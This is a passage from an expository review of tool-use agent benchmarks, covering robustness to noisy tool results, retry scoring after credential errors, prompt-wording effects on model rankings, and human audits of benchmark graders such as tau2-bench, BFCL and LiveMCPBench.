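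Wang and colleagues state that altered tasks must be solvable, but they don't explain how they decided whether a task was, and they report no audit like the one for ToolRobustBench. One of their examples is doubtful. A customer wants to know how many suitcases a reservation includes, and the correct record says one. The altered record says three and also changes the cabin to first class. An agent that sees only the altered record cannot know that the answer is one. The task is solvable only if a second call or another tool returns the correct record.

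Average success fell by 20.8%. Judging by the scores, this must be a relative drop. The next table gives averages over the 25 model configurations in the published results. VitaBench is a set of interactive tasks such as ordering deliveries.

| Benchmark | Clean | Altered user messages | Altered tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |

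Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to problems with tools than to problems with users. They argue that a model can often guess what a badly worded message means, but can't guess facts that only a tool can supply. The tau2-bench and ToolRobustBench results fit this explanation, but on VitaBench the difference is less than two points.

The detailed results may not be fully reliable. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, each of the 16 listed models has exactly the same score on the clean messages as on those altered so that the customer tests the limits of the rules. Repeated runs would almost never produce this by chance, so someone may have copied the clean scores. GPT-4.1's clean score on delivery tasks is 38.0% in one table and 48.6% in another, a difference larger than many of the reported effects.

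The study also varied the step at which alterations occurred. For most models, alterations in the middle of a task did more harm than those near the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left by the end, but in the middle acts more confidently on whatever it has read. ToolRobustBench can't measure the effect of timing because each of its items involves only one call.

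Like ToolRobustBench, AgentNoiseBench includes a way to grade the steps as well as the outcome. Under this stricter measure, an agent succeeds only if the final result is correct and no step along the way departs from the task because of the noise:

$$\text{success} = \text{correct outcome} \times \prod_{i=1}^{T} \text{valid}_i,$$

where each factor is 1 or 0, and T is the number of steps. This excludes lucky successes. It also seems to fail an agent that follows a misleading result for one step, notices the mistake and corrects it, even though many people would call that robust.

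### Should a model retry after its credentials fail?

Even when an item has a good answer, evaluators can disagree about what it is. For example, Zhou and colleagues reward a retry after rejected credentials, while Zheng and colleagues treat a permission denial as usually not worth retrying.

The two errors aren't identical. Expired credentials can be renewed, whereas a user who lacks permission needs someone to grant it. Still, the scores from AgentRobustBench show how much depends on rewarding a retry:

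| Model | Clean | After a timeout | After rejected credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 66.8% | 3.5% |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 69.8% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 62.3% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 61.8% | 42.7% | 31.2% |
| TL-CodeLLaMA-2 | 65.3% | 30.7% | 35.7% |

Qwen3-8B passed almost as many items after a timeout as it did with no error, but hardly any after a credentials error. It seems to treat the two messages differently, as ToolRobustBench requires. TL-CodeLLaMA-2, a small model trained for tool use, did about equally well after either message. On the credentials items, its AgentRobustBench score is ten times Qwen3-8B's.

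Some models may have had an even better option than stopping. In one source item, a user wants to add a lunch to a calendar, and the call needs a security token. The toolkit includes `GetUserToken`, so after a message about expired credentials, a sensible agent might fetch a new token. The grader checks for the original call on the next turn, so it would presumably mark the `GetUserToken` call as wrong.

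ToolRobustBench avoids that problem by asking models to judge the error instead of making another call. The seven models it tested gave the expected answer about retrying in 94.9% of cases. They worked out the final result correctly less often (73.8%), so recognising whether to retry wasn't the main difficulty. However, these answers may not match how a model behaves as an agent, since it could correctly say that a retry is pointless and then retry anyway.

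An evaluator could accept several responses to each error, such as either getting a new token or telling the user when credentials fail. Publishing separate scores for each error, as Zhou and colleagues do, also lets readers exclude items they disagree with. Without the credentials items, o4-mini's average drop after errors shrinks from 27.6 to 20.9 points, while TL-CodeLLaMA-2's rises slightly, from 33.3 to 34.1. The gap between the two models grows from about 6 points to 13.

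## Whether model comparisons survive a change of wording or format

Leaderboards rank models, so the gaps between models matter more to readers than any single score. If a new wording lowered every model's score by five points, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change only if the wording affects some models more than others.

Before most tool benchmarks existed, researchers knew that changes to a prompt could have large effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy could vary by up to 76 points across equivalent prompt formats. Tools could plausibly reduce this variation, because a program that counts the atoms in a molecule returns the same number every time, while a model that counts them itself may give different answers depending on how the question is phrased.

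In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether tools make comparisons between models more stable. One prediction they wrote down beforehand was that tools would halve the effect of wording on every pair of models. Instead, tools made many of the comparisons less stable.

### Wording spread

Their measure is the wording spread, the range of the gap between two models:

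$$\text{wording spread} = \max_w\,[A(w) - B(w)] - \min_w\,[A(w) - B(w)],$$

where A(w) and B(w) are the two models' accuracies under wording w. Here is an invented example with five wordings:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| A's lead | −10 | −10 | −10 | −5 | +10 |

A's lead ranges from −10 to +10 points, so the wording spread is 20 points. A leaderboard would put A first if it used wording 5 and B first if it used any of the others. A large spread doesn't always reverse the order, though. If A's lead ranged from 5 to 25 points, the spread would also be 20, but A would rank first under every wording.

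The spread can't be negative, and random noise tends to increase it, so even two perfectly stable models would show a small spread. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski treat spreads below five points as zero.

### The same questions with and without tools

The main experiment tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions about molecules, graphs (networks of linked points) and sheet music, and numerical questions about financial tables and mathematics. Each question had five wordings, which differed in the order of their parts and in how they asked for the answer. For example, one ended with "Reply with a single letter" and another with "Respond with only the option letter".

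Giving a model tools changes several things at once. The model gets a longer prompt, writes more text before answering, decides whether to make a call, and perhaps receives new information. To separate these, the researchers ran the same questions under matched conditions:

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model answers at once, on a line that starts with "ANSWER:" |
| Reasoning | The model can write out its thinking before it answers |
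| Tools | The prompt describes the tools, and the model can make up to six calls before it answers |
| Empty tools | As above, but every tool returns "no information" |
| Supplied report | The prompt already contains the tool's result, and there is nothing to call |

The answer line avoids a scoring problem. Some multiple-choice tests count whichever option letter has the highest probability of being the first word of the response, regardless of what the model writes. With that method, the median spread on graph questions was 25 points, compared with five when the answer was read from the answer line. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording on these questions therefore came from the scoring, as with the "Miami, FL" item. On molecule and music questions, the scoring method made little difference.

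In the tools condition, the model writes its calls as lines of plain text, such as `CALL heavy_atom_count()`. The molecule tools take no arguments because they automatically read the molecule being asked about. Each type of question has its own tool, so a model that calls the matching tool gets the answer.

### Less stable comparisons with tools

On molecule questions, the median wording spread was 17 percentage points when models had to call the tool and 2 points when the prompt contained the tool's report. Compared with reasoning alone, tools increased the spread in 37 of 60 molecule comparisons (15 pairs of models, each tested on four notations) and reduced it in two. In the other domains, between a quarter and two fifths of the comparisons also became less stable. The typical increase was 12 points for molecules and three to eight points elsewhere.

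A few models caused most of the instability in some domains. Every comparison in the graph domain that became less stable included Llama-3.1-8B, and every such comparison in mathematics included Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Some rankings also reversed, meaning that one model led another by more than five points under one wording and trailed it by more than five under another. With tools, this happened to four of the 15 pairs of models on molecules, four on music and two on mathematics. It never happened without tools, whether or not the models reasoned first.

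The reversals had little practical effect. Someone who picked the best model using one wording and then ran it with the other four would have lost three points of accuracy on average in music, and less than one point elsewhere. Reversals mostly matter to people who care about exact rank, such as developers announcing that their model has overtaken a rival.

### The model that sometimes didn't call

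One question asks for the number of heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen) in a molecule written as `C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br`. The molecule has eight carbon atoms (C) and two bromine atoms (Br), so the answer is ten. Qwen3-8B called `heavy_atom_count` and answered correctly under four of the five wordings. Under the other wording, which shows the molecule before the question, it started counting atoms in prose, ran out of space before making any call, and answered incorrectly. When the prompt contained the tool's report, Qwen3-8B answered correctly under all five wordings.

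The wording hadn't stopped the model from understanding the question or reading the tool's result. It had changed whether the model used the tool at all. The same thing happened across the whole set of molecule questions. These are the average results for the four models whose call frequency varied most:

| Model | Reasoning | Tools | Supplied report | Call frequency | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
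| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 92% | 99% | 84% | 43 points |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 75% | 98% | 50% | 27 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 94% | 99% | 89% | 22 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55% | 94% | 100% | 90% | 26 points |

Phi-4 was the most accurate of the six models when reasoning without tools and the least accurate with tools, because it made a call only half the time. It scored 98% when the report was supplied, which shows that it can use the information once it has it. A reader who saw only an accuracy table might wrongly conclude that Phi-4 is bad at questions about molecules or at using tools.

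Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each model's accuracy into how often it calls and how well it does with and without a call:

$$\text{acc}(w) = a_w^0 + c_w\,(a_w^1 - a_w^0).$$

Here c is the share of attempts with at least one call, a¹ is the accuracy of those attempts, and a⁰ is the accuracy of the rest. Suppose Model B from the invented example is always right when it makes a call and right half the time when it doesn't. Its 80% accuracy under wording 5 then means it made a call in 60% of attempts, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Its average accuracy over the five wordings is 95%, which means it made a call in 90% of attempts on average. Under wording 5, its call frequency is 30 points below that average, which accounts for the whole 15-point drop in accuracy.

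With real data, accuracy after a call can change as well. The researchers therefore compare each wording with pooled values for all five, marked with an asterisk, and credit call frequency with

$$C_w = \tfrac{1}{2}(c_w - c_*)\left[(a_w^1 - a_w^0) + (a_*^1 - a_*^0)\right].$$

The rest of the change comes from changes in accuracy, both when the model makes a call and when it doesn't. Averaging the two accuracy gaps avoids having to decide which factor changed first.

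By this method, call frequency accounts for 94% of the variation in the gaps between models on molecules, 75% on graphs and 57% on music. On tables and mathematics, it accounts for less than 10%.

The split is arithmetic and doesn't prove that missed calls caused the errors, because a model might skip the tool mainly on questions it would have got wrong anyway. But results on individual molecule questions support a causal link. For the four models in the table, when a model called the tool under some wordings of a question but not others, its answer switched between right and wrong on about 60% of those questions. When it called the tool under every wording or under none, its answer switched on 0.5% to 28%.

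Two results are a good answer to the objection that the spread with supplied reports is small only because the questions had become easy, leaving models that score 98–100% almost no room to vary. In music, where the tools are less reliable, models scored only 57–60% with the report supplied, and no comparison became less stable than with direct answers. The researchers also replaced about a quarter of the supplied molecule and graph reports with wrong ones. Accuracy on molecules fell by 23 to 26 points, but again no comparison became less stable.

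### What removed the effect and what didn't

If missed calls cause the instability, getting models to make the call every time should remove it. The next table shows how several changes to the molecule experiment affected three models. The middle columns give the range of call frequency across wordings, in percentage points. The last column counts the comparisons that were clearly less stable than they were with direct answers.

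| Change | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Less stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Half of the tool reports are wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |
| All wordings end with the same sentence | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| New tool description, version 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| New tool description, version 2 | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| One refusal of any answer without a call | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |

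With version 1 of the new description, all three models made a function call at least 94% of the time, and the instability disappeared. With version 2, most of the instability remained. Rewriting the description, which most readers never see, could therefore make a benchmark's ranking more or less stable.

Wrong reports also removed the instability, but for a less welcome reason, which was that calling no longer helped much. The models still called as unevenly as before, but that unevenness mattered less.

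The refusal result fits the explanation less well. Llama's call frequency still varied by 21 points, but only one of 12 comparisons remained clearly less stable.

Quadrupling the maximum answer length hardly changed how consistently Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 called functions. The model did reach the limit in the heavy-atom example, but the limit generally wasn't the reason these two models failed to make calls.

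Many models have a native interface, a built-in format for tool calls that their developers trained them to use. When the researchers switched from text lines to this interface, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called a tool on every molecule question under every wording. The number of less stable comparisons fell from 10 of 12 to none on molecules, from 4 of 9 to 1 on graphs, and from 6 of 9 to none on music. Most commercial agents use a native interface, so the 17-point spread probably overstates the problem for them, at least on tasks where the need for a tool is this obvious.

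For some models, the sentence asking for the answer caused the change in how often they made function calls. "Respond with only the option letter" reduced calls the most overall. The researchers separately tested Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model. It made a call in at most 3% of molecule attempts under the wording with that instruction, and in at least 61% under each of the others. When every wording ended with the same sentence, it always made a call.

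It's debatable whether this is a failure. A model that replies with only a letter has followed the instruction literally, and a line containing a call would break it. But the prompt also describes the tools and how to use them, and "Reply with a single letter" is just as restrictive yet had much less effect on this model. The prompt seems to have contained a conflict that the model resolved inconsistently.

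Different wordings reduced calls in different models, so removing one bad wording wouldn't fix the problem. Agreement among the six models on the order of the wordings was at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called a tool under almost every wording, while the smaller ones varied. Size alone doesn't ensure consistency, though, since the older 72-billion-parameter model varied more than any of the Qwen3 models.

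### Tools that provide only part of the answer

The table and mathematics tools return values that the model still has to combine. For example, it may look up two rows of a financial table and then use a calculator to find the percentage change between them. On these questions, most models scored lower with tools than with reasoning alone. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55% to 22% on the table questions.

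How often a model calls tools explains little of the instability here. A model can make the same number of calls under two wordings but look up different rows or use the numbers differently. With empty tools, four of the models kept calling until they reached the limit in 17% to 68% of table attempts. Empty tools made 32 of the 45 table comparisons less stable than reasoning alone, while working tools made 15 less stable. Much of the instability on tables therefore seems to come from running the loop of calls and replies rather than from the information in it.

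The native interface was a less reliable fix on these questions. On tables, it reduced the number of less stable comparisons from six of nine to four. All four included Mistral-Small-24B, which called a tool in 28% to 90% of attempts, depending on the wording. On mathematics, the native interface increased the number of less stable comparisons from zero of three to two, and how often Qwen3-8B called a tool ranged from 24% to 84% of attempts.

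Partial tools don't always cause instability, though. When models had only two of the graph tools and had to work out most answers from lists of neighbours, none of the nine comparisons was less stable than with direct answers. The models were also less accurate.

### How far the results generalise

The study provides evidence mainly about whether a model calls a tool that plainly answers the question. It provides little evidence about choosing between similar tools or filling in arguments, which make up most of BFCL. Still, a model that makes no call fails any BFCL item that requires one, so wording that discourages calls would lower its score.

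The five domains aren't a representative sample either. Every domain except music qualified only if changing the wording shifted the gap between Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 by at least two points without tools. This requirement excluded GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which both models score at least 95%.

Five wordings is also a small sample. When the researchers wrote five more for three of the models, the spread on molecules with tools nearly tripled, while the spread for direct answers grew by 12%. The 17-point figure therefore applies only to the original five wordings. When the researchers treated both the wordings and the questions as random samples, only six of the 37 less stable molecule comparisons were still clearly less stable. There is good evidence that wording can upset a comparison, but only weak evidence about how much a typical rewording would do so.

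All the models are open, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026. The tests used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, so random word choice can't explain the differences. When Qwen3-8B was tested with random sampling, its call frequency varied by 40 points, compared with 43 under greedy decoding.

The models also ran without the long private reasoning that many current models use. When the researchers switched reasoning on for Qwen3-8B, the model called a tool on only 12% of molecule questions, down from 84%. They did not pursue this further, so it's unclear whether comparisons between reasoning models are more or less stable.

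Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend that leaderboards publish call frequency and the gaps between models under several wordings, alongside accuracy. They also suggest running each model with the tool's report supplied. If two models perform equally well with the report but differ when they must fetch it, the difference comes from their tool use rather than their knowledge.

### BFCL's format-sensitivity test

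BFCL can run a model in two modes that format tool descriptions and calls differently. In native mode, the software passes the tool descriptions through the model's own calling interface. In prompt mode, it writes them into the prompt as text and extracts the call from the text of the reply. The same model's scores can differ by 10–20% between the two, according to *BFCL Practical Guide*, which advises researchers always to report the mode. A gap between the scores of two models in different papers may therefore exist only because one ran in native mode and the other in prompt mode.

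The format-sensitivity test that Gorilla added in BFCL's fourth version is scored separately and doesn't count towards the total, so a model could do badly on it and keep its place in the ranking. People who run BFCL through EvalScope won't see the result at all, because none of the 22 sets of items that EvalScope runs covers format sensitivity, though its overview of the benchmark mentions it.

*Notation Matters* adapted BFCL's prompt mode so that both the tool descriptions and the calls could use other notations, and ran about 2,040 tasks. Each prompt explained the notation and included a template for the call. The parser treated the model's entire reply as the call and read it strictly, so a correct call followed by a friendly sentence would presumably fail. In multi-turn tasks, only the descriptions could change, because BFCL's grader for those tasks expects calls in Python.

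Formatting failures can have a large effect on scores. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a short instruction that described the expected JSON format but contained no advice on choosing tools or arguments. Its BFCL score rose by 21.3 points. A full set of instructions that also explained how to do the task raised it by only 11.3 points. Many of the model's failed calls were apparently correct except for their format. Models do need to follow the format, because ordinary software has to read the call, but a developer can often fix formatting errors with one sentence in the prompt.

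Format can change how models rank as well as their scores. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) replaced JSON calls with plain language and raised accuracy by 18.4 points across ten models. Open-weight models gained the most and overtook the flagship closed models.

Two evaluations can use the same items and call format and still differ in setup. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that results can depend heavily on the random seed, the system prompt, the template for multi-turn conversations, and how much of the model's earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. Papers often leave these details out, which makes it hard to tell whether a small lead comes from the model or from the setup.

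## Human audits of the graders

Two researchers found the "Miami, FL" mismatch while reading the failures in an experiment about wording. Vaghasiya and colleagues looked for such mistakes deliberately. In July 2026 they published an audit comparing the official verdicts on 496 tasks from four benchmarks with the verdicts of human experts. The verdicts differed on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Grader | Agent | Tasks | Disagreements |
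|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | AST matching and state grading | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| tau2-bench | state grading and checks on the reply | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | language model | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | language model | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench test agents on large collections of MCP tools. Three experts read the record of each attempt, including the calls, the tools' outputs and the final reply, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. A false failure is an attempt the experts passed and the grader failed, and a false pass is the reverse.

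The review took 89 hours of the experts' time, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three read every task, each spent less than four minutes on it, which is quick for a long conversation with many tool calls. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed before they resolved their differences.

### Why a state mismatch isn't always a failure

State grading detects whether the simulated system differs from the reference, but not whether the difference matters to the user. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that an agent failed 25 of 50 basic multi-turn items from BFCL, 20 because of a state mismatch and five because of an empty response.

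Some of the 20 mismatches were real failures, in which the agent had left out a necessary action. Others were grader errors. The grader compared whole objects when only a few fields mattered to the task, so a difference in punctuation or in an irrelevant field could fail an item. It also stopped some items before the agent reached a step that would have corrected the problem. The paper doesn't report how many of the mismatches were false failures.

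### $708 or $1,628?

The audit's main example of a false failure comes from tau2-bench. A customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The other two reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It then completes an upgrade and the cancellations, and repeats the total at the end.

All five expected calls match the reference, and so does the final database. But tau2-bench also searches the agent's reply for required text, which in this task is "1628". The reply doesn't contain it, so the agent fails the whole task. According to Vaghasiya and colleagues, 1628 is a total that includes the reservations the customer is cancelling, so the agent could have passed only by giving the customer a wrong number.

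The paper lists this case under tau2-bench's retail tasks, although it concerns flight bookings. The rules for reservations and cabin changes are part of the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark. Either the 112 "retail" tasks include some airline tasks or the example comes from outside the sample, so it may not be among the false failures the audit counted.

An earlier audit, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), reported a different fault in an airline task about reservation XEHM4B. The reference upgraded the booking to economy, but the auditors read the policy as requiring an upgrade to business class before cancelling. If they are right and the fault remained in 2026, an agent that matched the reference database also broke the airline's rules, and the experts' pass is debatable.

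### A return that the agent never made

In the audit's example of a false pass, a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The unchanged database matches the reference state, and nothing else in the grading requires a return, so the agent passes.

This case is less clear than the first. An unchanged reference state means that the task's author didn't expect a return. That may have been a mistake, or the author may have meant the conversation to end with a transfer to a human. In two retail tasks, the original references returned three items before transferring the customer, and Cuadron and colleagues corrected them to return nothing. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't publish the conversation or the order numbers, so readers can't check which explanation applies.

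When a grader checks the final state of the database, an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that ends every conversation immediately. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original tau-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. Many airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and refusing leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the airline tasks in tests by Cuadron and colleagues, about seven points more than the agent that does nothing.

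Checking the reply for required text helps only if that text is hard to produce by accident. When the required text is just "4", an agent can pass by sending the customer all the data it can find. The check can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict.

The final state also doesn't show whether the agent asked for permission. The airline policy in *τ-bench* (2024) requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to a booking, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as an agent that asks.

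BFCL penalizes an agent for asking the user a question, because the scripted user never answers. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found that the reference answer does something destructive without confirmation in 322 of the 734 reference turns (44%) in the basic multi-turn set. BFCL's state grader can also pass a model that didn't take the right type of action when it should have, a problem that *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines.

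### When a language model is the judge

The experts disagreed most often with LiveMCPBench's grader. Vaghasiya and colleagues scored this benchmark with OpenBench, a software package that calls a language model twice for each task. The first call lists the key points that a successful attempt should cover. The second compares the agent's attempt with this list and returns a verdict.

OpenBench generates a new list of key points in every run, so the same attempt may face a strict list in one run and a lenient one in another. LiveMCPBench includes steps written by people, but OpenBench uses them only if it fails to generate key points. Its default judge is gpt-4.1-mini, a weaker model than LiveMCPBench recommends. The 30.5% disagreement therefore applies to this default setup, and a stronger judge with a fixed list might do better.

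Vaghasiya and colleagues describe two other faults of model judges. A judge may credit an agent with completing a step when the record doesn't show that it did. A judge that grades only the final answer can't distinguish an answer the agent looked up from one it guessed. The researchers don't count how often each fault occurred.

Overall, the model judges disagreed with the experts on 22% of tasks (41 of 184), and the programs disagreed with them on 16% (51 of 312). This six-point gap isn't much evidence for either kind of grader, because the disagreement rates for the two benchmarks with model judges differ by much more than that.

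### LiveMCPBench's 23 runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

This looks alarming, but scores on a small benchmark vary a lot even with a perfect grader, because agents behave partly at random. If the result on each task is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the score is

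$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

where n is the number of tasks, p_i is the chance of passing task i, and p̄ is the average chance. The score varies this much only if every task has the same 69.4% chance of a pass. Normally, an agent passes some tasks almost every time and fails others almost every time, which makes the score steadier. For example, if it always passes 40 tasks, always fails 12 and passes the other 43 with a chance of 60%, the mean is still about 69% but the standard deviation is only 3.4 points.

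The observed 5.4 points is a little above 4.7, the maximum for independent results. With 23 runs, an excess this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the true value were 4.7, so it is weak evidence by itself. But LiveMCPBench's tasks surely differ in difficulty, which lowers the expected figure, so something probably affected many tasks in the same run, possibly a tool server outage or a change to the model behind the agent.

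The judge's randomness is less likely to explain the excess. OpenBench generates the key points and the verdict separately for each task, so this noise should be independent from task to task, and the 4.7-point limit already allows for it.

The 18.9-point gap between the best and worst runs also partly reflects the number of runs. If the standard deviation were 4.7 points, 23 runs would span about 18 points on average, and more runs would span more. The standard deviation is more useful for reading a leaderboard. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two runs of the same agent typically differ by about six points. If two models have one run each, a lead of less than about 15 points could be noise.

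The reruns can't show how much of the noise comes from the judge, because each run included both new attempts by the agent and new verdicts. The total variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[S \mid \text{attempts}]\big)}_{\text{agent}} + \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(S \mid \text{attempts})\big]}_{\text{judge}},$$

where S is the benchmark score. Full reruns measure only the sum. An erratic agent with a perfectly consistent judge could produce the same 5.4 points as a consistent agent with an erratic judge.

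An evaluator could separate the two sources of spread by saving one set of attempts and having the judge score it repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with new ones each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this experiment in their appendix but didn't run it. They also acknowledge there that the spread combines both sources, but in their methods section they attribute it solely to the evaluation, which the data can't support.

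### How much the audit shows

The audit tested only one agent on each benchmark, so it can't show whether the faults change any ranking. The rate of disagreement also depends on the agent. A false failure can occur only when the agent has done the task properly, so an agent that fails nearly every task will rarely receive one.

The effect on scores is also unclear for most of the benchmarks. For tau2-bench, the paper reports eight false failures and three false passes, so correcting them would raise the agent's score by about 4.5 points. It doesn't give this split for the other benchmarks, so correcting BFCL's 40 disagreements could change the agent's score by up to 20 points in either direction, or not at all.

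The researchers ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks each time, but they don't explain how they chose 200 of BFCL's 5,106 items. If they included a large share of multi-turn items, which offer more opportunities for a mismatch, the 20% doesn't apply to BFCL as a whole. They also don't report whether the experts knew the official verdict when they gave their own. At publication, the researchers had promised to release the records but hadn't yet done it, so outsiders couldn't check the 92 cases.

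The researchers also have a stake in the result, because they use the audit to introduce their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. Its grader runs small checks on the final state, such as whether a particular file exists, instead of comparing the whole state with a reference. A language model judges only matters like politeness or the clarity of a confirmation, and it can't overrule a failed check. If a call fails, the agent can read the error and try again, and the benchmark records successes after a retry separately.

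This design should avoid many of the false failures caused by irrelevant differences. However, small checks catch only the side effects that somebody thought to check for, while comparing whole states would show if the agent had also deleted another file.

Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 95.5% of 420 attempts (six models on 70 tasks each), and it never passed an attempt that the experts failed. The researchers caution that the audit used different tasks and models. These tasks were also fairly easy. The experts passed 365 of the 420 attempts, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time.

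| Model | Passes according to Tool-Veritas | Passes according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

Even a grader this accurate can distort comparisons. According to the experts, the first five models are within two tasks of each other, but Tool-Veritas puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight tasks ahead of GPT-4o-mini, and six of those eight are false failures.

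### A repaired checker for BFCL's single-turn items

In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues at Microsoft and Stanford (2026) separately checked BFCL's AST matching. They were building a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to make the right call, and they needed reliable grades to train it. They repaired BFCL's checker and ran the original and repaired versions on the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs for 2,351 single-turn items.

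The model's score rose from 84.1% to 86.7%. The repaired checker accepted 67 calls that the original rejected, and rejected six that the original accepted. By its standard, about 18% of the original failures were false. The researchers trace the errors to five weaknesses:

- The original rejects a list whose items are in a different order, even if the order doesn't matter.
- It requires every argument in the reference, even one that the model can leave out because the tool's default value is the same.
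- It is too strict about how text and dates are formatted.
- It can't properly compare objects that contain other objects.
- It can confuse a list of acceptable answers with a single answer that is itself a list.

The repaired checker also has weaknesses. It ignores order in all simple lists, so it would presumably accept a pair of coordinates in the wrong order. It also accepts longer pieces of text that are only similar to the reference. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed a random sample by hand, but some of the 67 calls may still be real mistakes.

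The two checkers disagreed on 3% of the items, while the experts disagreed with BFCL's graders on 20%. The studies used different models, but the gap suggests that most of BFCL's grading errors occur in multi-turn items.

BFCL's original checker did much worse on data it wasn't designed for. On 83,814 items from another dataset, Glaive, it gave GPT-5.3-chat a score of 44%, while the repaired version gave the model 88%. Researchers who reuse the original checker on their own items should therefore test it first.

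### Two audits of the same airline tasks

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task in the original tau-bench. They estimate that faulty references limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. In one retail task, the reference exchanges a product for the identical product, which the shop's policy forbids. Other references match only one of several valid solutions. One airline reference requires a new booking with no checked bags, although the policy also allows three, six or nine.

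They also found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks give the simulated customer too little information. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", but the grader accepts only one of them.

The researchers corrected the references, added detail to the instructions, and tested three models on both versions. The scores are averages of three runs.

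| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. There are only 50 of these tasks, so neither GPT-5's original deficit nor its lead over Claude is reliable. But its score rose by 34 points while Qwen's rose by nine, which suggests that faulty tasks had lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Part of the increase may reflect easier tasks, since clearer instructions help an agent as well as a grader.

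Some corrections are debatable. In one task, a customer says the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original reference only looks up the customer and the reservation, while the corrected one also cancels the reservation. A cautious airline might prefer the original.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the airline tasks independently and learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine have references that conflict with the policy, eight have ambiguous instructions, and eight have errors in the database or the grading.

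Across 13 agents, the average pass^5, the chance of passing a task five times in a row, was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Some of this difference comes from the method. The search for faults started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and leaving out such tasks raises the average even if some of them are merely hard. To guard against this, the researchers also looked for tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse, a better sign of a faulty reference, and checked each task by hand.

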